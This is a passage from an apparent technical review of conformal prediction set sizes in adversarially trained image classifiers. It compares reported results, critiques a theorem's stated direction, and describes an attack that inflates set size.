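| Adversarial | 2.54 | 14.29 | 23.73 | 17.75 |
| With entropy penalty | 2.45 | 13.29 | 21.19 | 16.47 |
| With Beta weighting | 2.50 | 11.61 | 18.54 | 16.56 |
| With both | 2.50 | 11.78 | 18.56 | 16.67 |

Some of the reduction in set size came from lower coverage, which fell from 94.4% to 93.5% on Caltech-256 with Beta weighting. Under PGD, coverage was close to 90% for every method. Beta weighting then made no real difference to the average set size on CIFAR-10 and reduced it only from 23.79 to 22.64 on CIFAR-100. The reduction on Caltech-256 was still large, from 43.20 to 35.39.

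Smaller sets usually came with lower accuracy. The most extreme case was TRADES with the entropy penalty on Caltech-256, where the average set under AutoAttack shrank from 22.82 to 15.03 classes while clean accuracy fell from 69.6% to 57.2%. Label smoothing, which raises entropy, made sets larger. On the same dataset, it increased the average under PGD from 43.20 to 46.39 classes.

Entropy does not depend on which class has which probability, and Beta weighting uses only the position of the true class, so neither change takes into account which wrong classes are involved. Both could make sets smaller without changing how consistent their contents are across inputs of the same class.

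### A theoretical case for smaller sets under attack

Qian and Xing concluded that adversarial training makes prediction sets smaller. They compared standard and adversarial training on attacked pictures, using one-step attacks for training, calibration and testing. Their conclusion therefore does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that adversarial training made the sets larger on clean pictures. The table gives Qian and Xing's CIFAR-10 results for a vision transformer calibrated at 8/255.

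| Perturbation limit in training | Set size, tested at 8/255 | Coverage, tested at 8/255 | Coverage, tested at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 7.97 | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| 4/255 | 4.38 | 90.7% | 93.6% |
| 8/255 | 2.71 | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| 12/255 | 1.11 | 90.0% | 70.7% |
| 16/255 | 1.46 | 90.3% | 67.1% |

The first three rows are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that adversarial training greatly reduces set size under attack. The last two rows are suspicious because coverage should be higher when the test attack is weaker than the calibration attack, but for these networks it was about 20 percentage points lower.

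One possible explanation is the kind of overfitting that Mądry and colleagues saw in networks trained on large one-step attacks. Each perturbation depends on the true label, so a network may learn to use the perturbation as a clue to the label. This clue would be fainter in a weaker attack. The sets of 1.11 and 1.46 classes are therefore poor evidence of robustness.

Qian and Xing also give a theorem. Let *P* be the probability of the true class and *t* the lowest probability that a class needs to enter the set. They assume that the remaining probability, 1 − *P*, is divided at random among the *K* − 1 wrong classes, with every division equally likely. A given wrong class then enters the set with probability $(1 - t/(1-P))^{K-2}$, so the expected number of wrong classes is

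$$(K-1)\left(1 - \frac{t}{1-P}\right)^{K-2}$$

Adding the coverage, with an allowance for differences between the calibration and test attacks, gives an upper bound on the expected set size.

This expression decreases as the ratio *t*/(1 − *P*) increases, although the paper describes it as increasing. With ten classes, a ratio of 0.2 gives 1.51 wrong classes and 0.3 gives 0.52. According to the theorem, adversarial training also lowers the ratio, which would make the bound larger rather than smaller.

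The two errors cancel out. According to the proof, adversarial training raises the true class's probability under attack and lowers the calibration scores, which raises *t*. Both changes would increase the ratio and so reduce the bound, as the paper concludes.

Even with the direction corrected, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee smaller sets. One network could have a bound of 3 and an average size of 2.5, while another has a bound of 4 and an average size of 2. Similarly, a theorem by Liu and colleagues shows that the Beta-weighted loss is an upper bound on expected set size, but lowering that loss need not shrink the sets. In both papers, the measurements are better evidence than the theorems.

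The findings on entropy also conflict. Qian and Xing attribute the smaller sets to increased entropy in their conclusion, although their proof relies on a higher probability for the true class. Liu and colleagues found that TRADES and MART had higher entropy under attack than ordinary adversarial training, and that penalising entropy usually made sets smaller. Higher entropy is therefore unlikely to explain smaller sets.

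The theorem also can't explain which classes appear in a set, because it assumes that the network divides the remaining probability at random among the wrong classes for each picture. Under that assumption, the second class for a picture of a frog is equally likely to be cat, ship or truck. Real networks prefer some wrong classes to others, as Tian and colleagues showed for cats with their label counts.

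### An attack on set size

Ordinary attacks try to cause a wrong prediction. Bao and colleagues designed one, the Optimal Size Attack (OPSA), that tries to make the prediction set as large as possible. For a picture with true class *y*, it maximises

$$\sum_{k} \sigma\left(\frac{z_k - z_y}{T}\right)$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class *k*, *T* is a temperature and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Each term is close to 1 if class *k* is far above the true class and close to 0 if it is far below. At a low temperature, the sum approximately counts the classes above the true one, all of which must enter any set that contains it. The attacker does not need to know the threshold.

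Raising a class's logit changes that class's term most when the logit equals the true class's, and adds almost nothing once it is well above. The attack therefore tends to raise several classes' logits slightly above the true class's, rather than one far above it.

Bao and colleagues also trained networks on these attacks, with a loss that includes the set size. During training, they split each batch of pictures in two, using one part to set the threshold and the other to update the weights. They tested ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, with coverage close to 90% in every case below:

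| Training | Clean accuracy | Set size, clean | Set size, ten-step PGD | Set size, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.5% | 4.15 | 4.46 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 77.8% | 1.51 | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| MART | 81.7% | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| OPSA | 89.2% | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

OPSA produced slightly larger sets than PGD for the first three networks, but not for the network trained on OPSA, which had the smallest sets on both clean and attacked pictures.

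The PGD-trained network is a weak baseline. Its accuracy on clean inputs is 48.5%, far below the 89.8% of the adversarially trained network in the study by Liu and colleagues. Their network started from one already trained to resist attacks. The PGD-trained network's predicted sets for clean inputs, which average 4.15 classes, are therefore a poor guide to what adversarial training usually does.

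The two studies also differ on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, where TRADES gave larger sets than ordinary adversarial training in one study and much smaller sets in the other. The more accurate network had the smaller sets in both studies, so clean accuracy predicts the order of set sizes here better than the training method does.

Clean accuracy does not predict which model will have smaller sets under attack. MART had higher accuracy and smaller sets than TRADES on clean images, but lower accuracy and larger sets under PGD. Both its accuracy and its set size therefore depended heavily on whether the images had been attacked.

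### How set size affects visible variation

The average set sizes suggest that people could see more variety in an adversarially trained network's sets even if its class rankings varied no more than a standard network's. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the standard network's sets contained 1.03 classes on average, so most must have had a single class, and changes in the second-ranked class would rarely show. The adversarially trained network's sets averaged 1.62 classes, so many more of them included a second class, which can differ from one frog picture to another.

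Under attack, the effect is reversed. A standard network's sets contain almost all ten classes, so the sets for two images of frogs are nearly identical even if the network ranks the classes differently for each image. An adversarially trained network's sets are smaller, so they can differ between images.

A fair comparison of set contents needs sets of equal size, because larger sets overlap more by chance. If two sets each contain frog, the correct class, and *m* of the nine wrong classes picked at random, they will share on average *m*/9 of their wrong classes. That is 11% when each set has one wrong class and 44% when each has four.

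Top-*k* lists avoid this problem because they all have the same length. This makes them better for measuring variation, though prediction sets are better for showing how many classes remain plausible for a picture. As with class rankings, the comparison should use only pictures that both networks classify correctly.

A similar check could help interpret individual sets. If a second network, trained the same way from a different random seed, adds the same class to the set for the same frog picture but not to the sets for most other frog pictures, that class probably reflects something in the picture. Seguin and colleagues found agreement between adversarially trained networks, which suggests that this could happen often, but they compared class rankings, not prediction sets.
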